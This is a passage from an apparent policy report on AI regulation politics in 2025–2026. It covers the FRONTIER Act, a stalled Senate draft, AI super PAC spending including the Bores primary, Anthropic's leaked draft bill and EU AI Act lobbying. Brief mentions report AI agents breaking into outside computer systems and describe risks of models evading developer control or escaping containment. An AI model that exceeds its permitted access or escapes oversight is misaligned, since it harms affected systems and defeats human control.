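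Carson's group, ARI, called the bill an improvement in *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, but still opposed the preemption clause and said the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. Obernolte defended the bill as "clear rules of the road" that would avoid a patchwork of state laws. The House referred it to two committees, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records no later action. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends in January 2027.

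### The Senate draft

By September 2026, several researchers had left leading AI companies and issued public warnings, and AI agents had broken into outside computer systems. Members of both parties wanted more oversight. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, was negotiating a bill with Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026) described the bill's terms, based on interviews with Senate aides and others close to the talks.

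Developers of the most capable models would have owed a "duty of care" to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could have blocked the release of an unsafe model, and the developer could have challenged the decision in federal court. In return, states would have lost the power to enforce their own laws on certain risks, such as the use of AI to design nuclear or biological weapons. California's SB 1047 had contained both a duty of reasonable care and a ban on releasing unreasonably dangerous models. Two years after Newsom vetoed it, the chair who had led the campaign for the moratorium was discussing federal versions of both ideas.

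Senators disagreed about who should test the models. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts. Cantwell, who was not one of the three main negotiators, said that meaningful legislation would require tests by scientists at the national laboratories, which have expertise in nuclear weapons. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) noted that the senators had not published the bill's text and that Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on AI before the August recess, saying he wanted to focus on child safety.

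The president was another obstacle. Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) reported that Trump remained opposed to regulation. Everett and Gold's *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026) reported that the talks had stalled by 29 September. Cruz said any committee vote would have to wait for the "lame duck" session between the election and the start of the new Congress.

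There is no good evidence that AI companies caused this failure. A lobbyist was involved in the negotiations, but the senators' public disagreements and a short calendar are enough to explain the delay. The delay also had mixed effects on the companies, which avoided a federal duty of care but remained subject to the state laws.

### After the November 2026 elections

Democrats won control of both chambers of Congress from January 2027 (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). Trahan had by then moved away from the preemption clause she introduced in July. On 19 November she published a summary of a revised FRONTIER Act that calls for "floor preemption", which would keep state laws that are more protective than the federal one and override weaker ones. A separate bill, the SAFE AI Act, would also keep stronger state laws, according to its outline. In the Senate, Cantwell set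 out her own framework for catastrophic AI risks in October. She is the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat and would normally become its chair.

A federal floor creates a problem because someone must decide whether the federal or state law is more protective. Suppose the federal law gives developers 72 hours to report any serious incident, while a state law gives them 24 hours but covers only incidents in which someone dies. If a court compares the statutes as a whole, it must choose one, but if it compares them clause by clause, a developer may have to obey parts of both.

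A federal floor would also take away most of what the companies wanted from preemption. They would have to follow the federal rule and still check every state for a stricter one, so they would have little reason to support the bill and some reason to fight it. Most bills will still need 60 votes in the Senate, and Trump could veto one that leaves the patchwork of state laws in place. The new majorities could reject a bill that removes it. If neither kind of bill becomes law, the state laws will remain in force, and Illinois's first compulsory audits will begin in 2028.

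## Lobbying and election spending by AI firms in 2025 and 2026

The AI industry's spending on lobbying and elections grew quickly in 2025 and 2026, though the totals need careful interpretation. The Congress that takes office in January 2027 will be the first that the industry spent heavily to shape. Companies pay lobbyists to persuade sitting legislators. They and their executives also try to influence who gets elected by giving to super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

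### What the lobbying totals count

Washington lobbying firms received almost $130 million for AI-related work in 2025, including a record $37.2 million in the fourth quarter, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Influence Spending Booms, Signaling Monumental Clashes Ahead*. Microsoft, Meta and Google spent the most, and OpenAI and Anthropic had some of the largest increases. *Generative Influence* (Tanglis and O’Grady, 2026), a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, found that 3,570 lobbyists, or 26 per cent of all those registered in Washington, reported working on AI at least once in 2025. The figure in 2022 was 1,332, or 11 per cent.

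Both numbers overstate how much of the lobbying was about AI. Lobbying firms do not have to divide a client's fee among the issues they work on. If a hospital chain pays a firm $100,000 to lobby on Medicare, taxes and AI, the whole $100,000 can be counted in the AI total. Bloomberg Government's search terms also included "smart glasses", "big data" and self-driving cars. In the headcount, a lobbyist who mentioned AI in a single filing counts as much as one who worked on nothing else.

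Other omissions make the totals too low. The $130 million excludes companies' spending on in-house lobbying staff, and neither study counts public relations or strategic advice, which firms can often sell without registering as lobbyists. Tanglis and O'Grady add that keyword searches miss filings that describe data-centre lobbying as "energy infrastructure".

The totals also include groups with opposing aims. The Recording Industry Association of America paid lobbyists more than $1 million in 2025, partly to defend copyright against AI developers, and a songwriters' society spent more on lobbying than Anthropic did. Intuit, which makes tax software, had 51 lobbyists who reported AI work, three more than Amazon. Tanglis and O'Grady write that the surge in lobbyists "has effectively throttled federal regulation of AI". The number of lobbyists cannot establish that, and Congress twice declined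 in 2025 to grant the preemption the industry wanted.

### The Fairshake model

The AI industry copied its election strategy from cryptocurrency companies, whose main super PAC is Fairshake. Crypto committees raised $197 million for the 2024 elections and spent $133 million of it, according to DL News. About $40 million went toward unseating Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a Democrat who chaired the banking committee and distrusted the crypto industry. When Brown lost, Fairshake took credit. Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said being anti-crypto was "a good way to end your career".

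Donald Trump won Ohio by 11 points that year, so Brown might have lost anyway. For the strategy to work, though, other politicians only had to believe that the money had beaten him. A super PAC that spends $40 million against one senator may deter his colleagues without spending anything against them. The cigarette makers had used the same reasoning in court.

An analysis of 59 ads from three of the biggest crypto committees, cited by DL News, found that none mentioned crypto. Few people choose a senator for his views on crypto, so an ad about a subject they care about is more likely to win votes. Such an ad also avoids starting a public argument about crypto regulation, and Culpepper argues that business does best when the public pays little attention to an issue. Uber, by contrast, made its own service the subject of its campaigns.

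Fairshake also gained allies in both parties. In *A crypto and AI money guide to election night*, Molly White (2026), who tracks crypto and AI election money, reports that the crypto industry spent about $10 million each in 2024 to help two Democrats, Elissa Slotkin and Ruben Gallego, win Senate seats. She notes that it stopped spending heavily on Democrats in general elections in 2026.

### Leading the Future and Public First

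The first large AI super PAC, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 with commitments of about $100 million. It supports light regulation and federal preemption of state AI laws. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, had given $25 million each by the end of the campaign, according to Stan (2026), *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. By comparison, their firm paid outside lobbyists about $1 million in 2025. Other large donors were OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, his wife Anna, and Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir. Reporters often treat the group as OpenAI's, as in Axios' *OpenAI has good opening night in 2026 primary season* (2026), although that article names individuals and an investment firm as the group's main funders.

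A rival network, Public First, formed a few months later to counter it and support stronger safeguards. One of its leaders is Brad Carson, whose other group, Americans for Responsible Innovation, opposed the preemption bills. The network includes three super PACs, which must name their donors, and a nonprofit, Public First Action, which does not have to. Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that Anthropic gave the nonprofit $20 million in early 2026 and was its only disclosed donor at the time. Carson says the network had already raised $30 million from other sources.

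*AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also gave $1 million to Public First, and that Anthropic has given the nonprofit millions of dollars on condition that it not spend the money on elections. The condition limits election spending less than it appears to, because a gift for the group's other work lets it put more of its remaining money into campaigns.

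AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated super PACs and nonprofits by late September 2026, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026). Much less reached congressional races. White counts $79 million in AI super PAC spending on 68 House and Senate seats, of which $50.2 million helped Democrats and $28.8 million helped Republicans. Some of the difference was still unspent on election day, and White's figure excludes state elections, where both sides also spent money, according to Chenoweth's *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (2026).

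### The Bores primary

Around 30 per cent of that $79 million went to the Democratic primary on 23 June 2026 for a congressional seat in Manhattan. The seat is among the most Democratic in the country, so the primary was certain to decide it. One candidate was Alex Bores, a former computer engineer who sponsored the RAISE Act in the New York Assembly. Leading the Future had opposed his original bill and accepted the weaker final version, but it still made him its main target.

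Leading the Future spent about $8 million against Bores. Groups that favour AI regulation spent $19 million supporting him, according to *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026). Stan attributes about $15 million of that support to Public First. Much of the rest probably came from Chris Larsen, a crypto billionaire and Anthropic investor who had pledged $3.5 million. A third candidate, assembly member Micah Lasher, received $10 million in support from former mayor Michael Bloomberg.

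There was so much AI money in the race that AI companies became a subject of the campaign, something Fairshake's advertisements had been careful to avoid. *A New York House primary has become an AI industry family feud* (Brown, Izaguirre and Riccardi, 2026) describes the arguments. Leading the Future called Bores the only candidate who was bought and paid for, pointing to Anthropic and its investors. Bores said that "AI megadonors" had set out to stop him because he had passed a strong safety law, and warned that their spending would deter other legislators. His rival Jack Schlossberg told him he was caught in a civil war between OpenAI and Anthropic.

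Lasher won with 39 per cent of the vote, and Bores came second, a few thousand votes behind. In his victory speech, Lasher told the "two big AI companies" that he would not take his cues from either.

Leading the Future spent $8 million and kept Bores out of Congress, but gained little else. The winner, Lasher, had co-sponsored the RAISE Act, supports a moratorium on new data centres, and promised to pursue much the same AI policies as Bores. Carson had said before the vote that his side would "win either way". It did win on policy, but Public First had spent about $15 million on Bores, who lost to someone it also liked. Adam Kovacevich, a former Google policy executive who leads a technology trade group, told Rogelberg that Public First wanted to be able to say it had elected a champion of AI regulation.

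The attacks may even have helped Bores. Nathan Calvin, the lawyer at Encode whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin supports Bores's cause, and little-known candidates normally gain some support over a long campaign. The $19 million spent in Bores's favor must also explain part of the rise, but much of that money came because of the attacks. Larsen said his decision to contribute "resulted directly from OpenAI's threats" to make examples of candidates.

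### The November 2026 results

Both camps had mixed results in the other primaries. In March, Leading the Future's candidates won Republican primaries in two Texas districts and one North Carolina district. Later that month, AI and crypto groups spent nearly $20 million on Democratic primaries in Illinois and mostly lost (Brown, 2026, *AI and Crypto spent nearly $20 million to reshape Illinois’s Democratic primaries*).

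After the summer, the AI groups became more cautious. By Sledge's count in late October, only 5 per cent of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Public anger about data centres had grown, and on election day voters rejected them in 40 of 41 ballot measures. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

Its largest bet on a competitive race was Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. Her Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. White's *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) lists results from the morning after the vote, including these:

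| Race | AI spending | Was the group's side successful? |
|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | $4.1 million for Graham, including her primary runoff ($4.8 million according to Stan) | No |
| Michigan Senate | Just over $1 million from Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, for Mike Rogers | No |
| Maine Senate | $810,000 from the same group for Susan Collins | No |
| North Carolina, 1st district | $509,000 from Leading the Future for Laurie Buckhout in her primary | She won the primary and lost in November |
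| North Carolina, 1st district | $612,000 from Guardrails Alliance, which wants stronger regulation, against Buckhout | Yes |
| Colorado, 8th district | $600,000 from Public First against Gabe Evans | Yes |
| Alabama, 2nd district | $960,000 from Public First for Rhett Marques in his primary | He won the primary and lost in November |

All the losing candidates in the table were Republicans, in a year when Democrats took both chambers of Congress. Public First did better when it opposed Republicans than when it supported them. The results are therefore better evidence of the national swing than of what voters thought of either camp's AI policy. Earlier in the year, AI ranked 29th of 39 issues by importance to voters in polling that Rogelberg cites, although 57 per cent of respondents in another poll thought its risks outweighed its benefits. Data centres may have mattered more, because people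 can object to a building near their home without having a view on frontier models.

Sam Altman said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Leading the Future finished the campaign with just over $20 million left.

### What a win rate can show

Fairshake did worse than the AI groups on election night. It and other crypto committees spent $64 million to keep Sherrod Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. A spokesman pointed out that the network had backed the winner in 86 of 93 races, or 92 per cent.

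*How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) sorts the races by how close they were and counts slightly fewer wins. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and 10 of the 18 competitive races, for a total of 84 out of 92, or 91 per cent. A group can raise its win rate by adding safe seats. Even if Fairshake's money had no effect and each competitive race were a coin toss, it would have expected to win 83 races, or 90 per cent.

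Fairshake's record looks much worse when measured by dollars instead of races, since about half of its $154.5 million backed losers. But this measure depends heavily on Ohio. It is also a poor test of whether the advertising worked, because a group that wants to change results has to spend where its candidate might lose, and it will lose some of those races even if its advertising works well. A better test would compare each race with a similar one that had no such spending, to see whether the money changed votes. The Bores primary doesn't allow this comparison because both camps were advertising at once.

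Money spent on a safe seat must have some purpose other than changing the result. White describes it as buying or rewarding loyalty. A new member of Congress may remember who paid for half a million dollars of advertising and may be more willing to take that donor's calls. Later votes are weak evidence that the money had this effect, because the groups choose candidates who already agree with them. A member whom Leading the Future supported may vote for preemption because of the money, or might have done so without it.

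Donors also hope to frighten politicians they never spend against. Kovacevich summarised Leading the Future's message as a warning that anyone who pushes AI regulation without the industry's input will become a target. The available evidence suggests that the warning had limited effect. Illinois's governor signed the state's audit law 13 days after Bores lost. Crypto's threat had limits too. *Crypto’s midterm spending spree stumbles as Democrats rack up big wins* (Lang and Price, 2026) reports that opposition from Democrats led the Senate to vote against advancing the Clarity Act, the industry's main bill, in September 2026, when Fairshake still had its reputation from 2024. But these examples include only politicians who acted despite the threat. Vote counts and spending reports would not show a legislator who read about Bores and decided not to introduce a bill.

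## Anthropic's draft federal bill and firms that ask to be regulated

In 2026 Anthropic staff gave a small number of congressional offices a draft federal AI safety bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026) says Politico learned of the effort from three people who knew about it.

Anthropic had already published the ideas behind the draft in June, in a framework for regulating four catastrophic risks. Quartz (2026) lists these as biological weapons, cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, loss of control over AI systems, and AI that speeds up AI development. Developers would have to test their models, publish summaries of the results, hire at least one qualified independent evaluator and protect their model weights. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated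 violations. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* reported that the company no longer thought transparency alone was enough.

### The draft and the FRONTIER Act compared

Representatives Obernolte and Trahan had already introduced a bill on the same subject, the FRONTIER Act, in July. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) called Anthropic's draft much weaker. That judgement holds for most, but not all, of the clauses that *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Hashim and Stanciuc, 2026) describes.

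| Question | Anthropic's draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who evaluates the largest developers? | Evaluators who register with the Commerce Department and certify themselves | Organisations that the department licenses |
| Who pays the evaluators? | The developer, but the fee may not depend on the result | The developer, under conflict-of-interest rules the department would write |
| How much harm must a model threaten before the government can block it? | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | The same |
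| Who can block it? | A federal court, if the department petitions | The Secretary of Commerce |
| How does a court treat the department's view? | "Without deference" | It overturns a final order only if the order is unreasonable or unlawful |
| Which state rules would it override? | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, plus any state power to suspend a model over catastrophic risk | Disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting |
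| Can the department set safety standards? | No | Yes, within 180 days, with a review every year |

Developers choose and pay their own evaluators under both bills, so a strict evaluator may lose customers to a lenient one. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) tries to offset this by licensing evaluators. An applicant must show that it is independent of the AI industry and that its testing plan is adequate. It can lose the licence if models it verified turn out to be unsafe, unless it had identified the problem and the developer ignored its advice. The licence matters more because the bill protects evaluators from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. Anthropic's draft set no standards that a lenient evaluator could fail. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI predicted that auditors would "inevitably compete with each other" to offer the least bothersome audits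 at the lowest price.

The two bills differ most on how to stop a dangerous model. Suppose government scientists believe a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, and the developer's scientists disagree. Under the FRONTIER Act, the secretary could suspend the model at once if the danger left no time for notice. A judge who later reviewed the final order would uphold it if the secretary had acted lawfully and reasonably, even if the judge would have decided differently. Under Anthropic's draft, the model would stay available until a court acted, and the judge would have to decide which scientists were right.

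The draft also directed the court to consider the harm that a blocking order would do to the developer, users and the public. Nathan Calvin of Encode, who said the draft made him "viscerally angry", noted that it did not direct the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. A judge would consider that harm anyway, because the department would have to prove it. But an instruction that mentions only the harm of blocking the model could change the outcome of a close case.

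Both bills use the same figures for deaths and damage, but Anthropic's lists fewer dangers. According to Reuters, the risk had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that evaded its developer's control. The FRONTIER Act adds chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons, and serious crimes that a model commits without meaningful human oversight. Anthropic's grounds for blocking a model also omit AI that speeds up AI development, one of the four risks in the company's own June framework.

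Both bills would make their own procedure the only federal way to stop a model over such a risk. The FRONTIER Act overrides state rules on three subjects, and a plain ban on releasing dangerous models, like the one New York's legislature passed in 2025, does not clearly fall under any of them. Anthropic's draft went further and would have prevented state legislatures and state courts from suspending a model on catastrophic-risk grounds. Calvin concluded that the draft "likely makes it harder than under existing law" for a court to block a model.

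The draft gave the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or to define a safe model, so only Congress could have strengthened these rules later. Hashim found this hard to reconcile with the views of Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, who had recently said that AI might be able to improve itself without human help in 2027. The FRONTIER Act is more flexible but has a similar flaw. The department may raise but not lower the thresholds of computing power, revenue and spending that determine which companies the bill covers. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to amend the law to cover them.

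Anthropic's draft was stricter than the FRONTIER Act about what happens inside AI labs. Hashim says it has good provisions on companies' security and ways to handle both the risks of automated AI research and containment failures, in which a model escapes the systems meant to confine it. The FRONTIER Act requires large developers to explain how they secure their model weights and all frontier developers to report a loss of control within 72 hours, but it does not name automated AI research as a risk.

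### Anthropic's reply

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics within days. Mowshowitz (2026) quotes his reply at length and disputes it in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said policymakers had asked what the June framework would look like as a bill, and that the draft put it into legislative language. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because some of the company's newer ideas were not ready. He also said the harm thresholds came from California law, but agreed that it was probably time to reconsider them.

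This accounts for much of the draft, but the draft was weaker than the framework on two points. The framework called for a qualified evaluator, while the draft let evaluators attest to their own qualifications. The framework also asked for the government to have the power to block models, but the draft only let it ask a court to block them.

Cimino defended the role of the courts, arguing that the power to halt a model is substantial and that the law should guard against its abuse, as it does when officials seek urgent court orders over workplace dangers. The fear of abuse is reasonable, because a provisional order under the FRONTIER Act can last 45 days, during which a court can hear only constitutional objections to it. A mistaken or punitive order of that length would cost a company that earned $50 billion a year from one model about $6 billion in sales. Hashim thought the draft reflected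 Anthropic's experience as the target of "a capricious executive branch".

Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, took the risk of abuse seriously but rejected the comparison with workplace safety, because workplace accidents are ordinary dangers and some mistakes with frontier AI may be impossible to undo. Even workplace safety law lets the government obtain a temporary order before the employer has been heard. Mowshowitz wanted the government to have a formal power to take a model down first, and the developer to have a quick way to challenge that decision in court. This would address Anthropic's main worry better than the FRONTIER Act does, while still keeping the model down during the dispute.

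Cimino conceded that the preemption wording was "not precise enough" and said Anthropic would revise it to make clear that states could set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a laboratory's ability to shut down a model. Bullock had raised a similar objection in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026), where he called the FRONTIER Act's predecessor the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that its sweeping preemption would make it do more harm than good.

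Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, returned to the subject in December, after Bullock wrote that the company's leaders say sensible things about legislation but should now be judged by their actions. 华尔街见闻's *网友炸锅，Anthropic CEO承认“幕后推动”AI法案* (2026), a Chinese news report, summarises Amodei's reply. Amodei took responsibility for the overly broad preemption clause and for making loose ideas look like a finished bill. He said he had not read the text because it was not a serious attempt to pass a law. For a real attempt, as with California's SB 1047, he said he would have read every word twice and spent weeks in Washington.

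That may be true, but the congressional offices could not have known which drafts Anthropic's chief executive had read. Staff who are short of time and technical knowledge may start from whatever text they have, and a developer's first offer can then limit what negotiators ask for.

### How the leak changed the outcome

Before 16 October, only Anthropic and a few offices could argue about the draft, and any of those offices could have copied a clause into a bill without disclosing its source. Four days after publication, Anthropic had promised to rewrite the preemption language, and every office that had the draft knew what was wrong with it. The company's expertise counted for less once other experts could read the same text, as Culpepper's theory of quiet politics predicts when an issue becomes salient. This protection was accidental, because it depended on someone giving the document to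 a reporter.

The leak probably had less effect on Congress's wider position on preemption. Trahan's move to a version of the FRONTIER Act that keeps stronger state laws came only in November, after Democrats had won both chambers, and the election explains that change at least as well as the leak does.

Anthropic may have had more influence on a bill it did not write, the unpublished Senate draft by Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar. Semafor reported that frontier developers and advocacy groups were commenting on the draft. According to Newsquawk (2026), which relays a report by the news outlet Punchbowl, the senators were close to proposing the bill when disagreements with Anthropic put it on hold. The company reportedly objected to giving the Commerce Department a continuing power to seek injunctions against models. If this is right, Anthropic helped delay a federal safety bill over the issue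 on which its own draft was weakest. However, the report relies on unnamed sources, and the senators also had disagreements of their own.

### The charge that strict rules shut out rivals

Safety advocates accused Anthropic of asking for too little regulation. Other critics accuse AI companies of seeking excessive rules so that compliance costs keep out competitors, as Stigler's theory would predict.

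The accusation became common in May 2023, when Sam Altman proposed to a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency license the development of the most capable models. OpenAI was then ahead, so a licensing system could have slowed the companies trying to catch up. Altman also said the rules should not burden small companies and open-source developers, and sparing them would have weakened the barrier. Congress never came close to creating the agency, so OpenAI never had to operate under a licence. Two years later, Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous. OpenAI had many more rivals by then, so if it had wanted licences mainly as a barrier, it would have had more reason to ask for them in 2025 than in 2023.

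Amodei's proposals revived the argument. In September 2026 he called for the industry to slow down, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind supported the call. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, which Amodei published in November, set out possible legislation that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators working inside the laboratories, and government power to block risky training. Developers would also wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Axios' *AI leaders beg* (2026) reported that David Sacks, the Trump adviser who had helped lead the drive for preemption, called this plan "regulatory capture".

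A waiting period would help the leading company less than the accusation implies. Suppose the leader is six months ahead of an American rival, and each must wait 90 days after reaching a given capability level. The leader waits first, and its lead shrinks to three months. When the rival reaches the same level, it waits too, and the lead returns to six months. The rule would tend to preserve the order of the companies it covers, which suits whoever is ahead. But a foreign developer outside the rule would gain three months on the leader each time the leader had to wait.

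The cost of audits is a weak barrier to newcomers if the law exempts small companies. An outside assessment costing $20 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a company earning $100 million a year. The FRONTIER Act would exempt such a company, because it requires continuous assessment only of companies with more than $5 billion in revenue over three years. At that level, three years of assessments would cost $60 million, or 1.2 per cent of revenue.

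The accusation is more plausible for models with public weights. A company can obey an order to suspend a model if it has kept the weights private, but it cannot recall copies of weights it has published. Rules built around suspension therefore favour companies like Anthropic. Amodei's December post drew nearly 1.9 million views, and some critics claimed its real purpose was to suppress open models that threaten Anthropic's business. But being unable to recall a dangerous model is also a good safety reason to treat open weights differently, so a company might ask for the same rule whether it was self-interested or sincere.

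The October draft fits the barrier theory badly, because self-certified evaluators are cheap for everyone, including new rivals. A company that wanted to keep them out would have asked for a licensing requirement. The draft looks more like an attempt by Anthropic to limit what the government could do to it.

### Evidence about motive

A company's motive matters because Carpenter and Moss's test for capture requires intent, although a sincere company can also ask for a bad law. The best evidence of motive comes from requests that go against the company's own interests. Anthropic's support for SB 53 is weak evidence, since Anthropic wrote at the time that the law "would formalize practices" it already followed. Its opposition to the state-law moratorium in 2025 is more informative. Semafor's *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill* reported that the company angered White House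 staff by lobbying members of Congress against preemption. The moratorium would have spared Anthropic many state rules, and the company had good commercial reasons to stay on friendly terms with the administration. But its opposition may also have benefited it, since a reputation for safety may attract customers and employees.

Private requests are also better evidence than public ones, because a company gets no public credit for them. Anthropic's record on this is mixed. Amodei says that after SB 53 became law, the company promoted stronger bills in Florida, Tennessee, Utah, Louisiana and Massachusetts, and played a key part in passing the Illinois law, which requires audits. But according to Hashim, the draft Anthropic gave to Congress would have overridden the Illinois law.

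Whether a company already practises what it proposes is a useful test of its sincerity only for some measures. A developer can hire demanding evaluators and publish their criticism without waiting for Congress, and if it refuses, its calls for compulsory evaluation are less believable. But a company that adopted a 90-day wait alone would fall behind its competitors, so it may sincerely want a law that makes everyone wait even if it doesn't wait now.

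Amodei has promised to take an active part in state and federal legislation in the coming months. Trahan's revised bill is a fairly clear test of whether Anthropic wants preemption mainly for its own convenience, because it would leave the company subject to both the federal rules and any stronger state ones. A company with that motive would resist the clause, especially in private meetings.

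## The EU AI Act: lobbying before and after a law is passed

In the United States, companies have mostly fought over bills that failed or state laws that cover little. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) is a general AI law, and companies kept lobbying over it after it passed. It bans some uses of AI, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring and law enforcement, and has separate rules for general-purpose models.

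The European Commission proposes EU laws. The European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, each adopt their own version, and the three institutions settle the differences in closed meetings called trilogues. The Commission's proposal for the AI Act, published in 2021 before ChatGPT existed, focused on what people use AI for.

### General-purpose models in the draft

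By 2022 legislators were considering whether to treat general-purpose systems as high-risk regardless of how customers used them. That September, OpenAI sent officials a seven-page paper opposing this, as Perrigo (2023) reported in *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation*. The company argued that GPT-3 was not itself a high-risk system, though customers could use it in high-risk ways. It asked legislators to drop an amendment covering AI that produced text or images people could mistake for human work. It also wanted to exempt minor uses in hiring and education, such as drafting a job description.

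Parliament's version of June 2023 gave OpenAI much of what it had asked for. It dropped the amendment and gave developers of "foundation models" a shorter list of duties. It also added an exemption that Daniel Leufer of the digital rights group Access Now said "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI". But Google and Microsoft had made the same case, and some conservative members of the European Parliament (MEPs) also thought the stricter approach would cover harmless activities. OpenAI said policymakers had asked for its views. Its paper may have contributed to the changes, but they could have happened without it.

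Companies had better access than their critics. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) counted 97 meetings on AI between senior Commission officials and outsiders in 2023. Companies and trade associations had 84 of them, civil society groups 12 and academics one. Corporate Europe Observatory campaigns against corporate lobbying, but it took these numbers from official disclosures. The numbers are weaker evidence of influence than of access, because companies also ask for meetings when they are losing. MEPs' reported meetings on AI peaked at 67 in March 2023, the month Parliament's lead negotiators proposed classing systems like ChatGPT as high-risk.

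Some of the lobbying was very detailed. Meta sent governments a 134-page table laid out like the negotiators' working document, but with "Meta's suggestion" in the column for the agreed text. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models. On 13 October, Microsoft sent them a paper adapted to a new plan for tiers of models, four days before the press reported the plan.

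Companies had more success with the definition of high risk. The Commission had proposed counting every AI system in a listed field, such as employment, as high-risk. Uber and others objected, and the negotiators agreed on a filter that lets a company decide that its own system poses no significant risk. Parliament's own lawyers warned that this left producers "wide room" to choose whether the law applied to them. The final Act kept the filter but required companies to register in a public database any system they had exempted.

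### The French, German and Italian paper

In November 2023, when negotiations were almost over, Italy, France and Germany, three of the largest member states, opposed binding rules for foundation models. Their paper *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) proposed "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Developers would publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. They would face no sanctions at first. The paper also opposed stricter duties for a top tier of models.

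The French start-up Mistral, then a few months old, had argued for much the same. Its adviser Cédric O, a former French digital minister, wrote that Parliament's rules would in effect ban European language models. Fortune (2024) reported that its chief executive, Arthur Mensch, said a two-tier system would discourage innovative newcomers. A top tier would at first have applied mostly to American companies, which might have helped Mistral, but Mistral intended to build models that would fall in that tier too.

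In February 2024 Microsoft announced a €15 million investment in Mistral. *Mistral AI, Microsoft talks overlapped with lobbying EU AI Act* (Bertuzzi, 2024) reported that the two companies had been negotiating while Mistral was lobbying on the Act. Kim van Sparrentak, an MEP who had worked on the Act, said European regulators had "been played". In *France had no prior knowledge of Microsoft's Mistral AI deal* (Coulter and Thomas, 2024), a French official said the government had not known of the deal and had not lobbied for Microsoft. That is plausible, since France wanted a national AI champion regardless of who invested in it. Mistral seems more likely than Microsoft to have influenced the French position, because Mistral had a former minister to make its case.

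The three governments lost on their main demand in December 2023, when the negotiators agreed on binding duties for all general-purpose models and stricter ones for models with "systemic risk". The European Commission puts the threshold for the stricter duties at 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the figure California later used. An interviewee had told Wei and colleagues that companies were trying to raise the threshold. Article 55 of the 2024 Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to test them, including by simulating attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks.

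The concessions were mostly for open-source models, according to IRIS's *Mistral AI in Microsoft's Orbit*. After Microsoft's deal with Mistral, Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, told Reuters that Parliament had been right not to weaken the safety rules for the most powerful models (RTÉ, *Microsoft's deal with Mistral AI faces EU scrutiny*). The Act does not specify how a developer should test for systemic risks or how much testing is enough.

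### Who wrote the Code of Practice

The legislators left those details to a Code of Practice. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that follows it has a straightforward way to show that it complies with the Act. One that doesn't sign must convince the Commission that its own methods are adequate, which Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* describes as much more work.

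In September 2024 the Commission appointed thirteen independent experts to draft the Code, and about 1,000 people took part in the consultation. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, an investigation with the German group LobbyControl, found that model developers had more access than other participants. Developers had their own workshops with the experts who led the drafting. Other participants could speak only if given a slot. They submitted questions through an online tool and voted on them, and the organisers normally considered the top ten. Civil society groups got their own workshop only after the third draft, when organisers told them that only minor changes were still possible.

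There was some reason to treat developers differently, since they would have to carry out the tests. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered developers. But the workshops let developers answer objections without their critics hearing the exchange, and participants said the organisers had not shared the minutes as promised.

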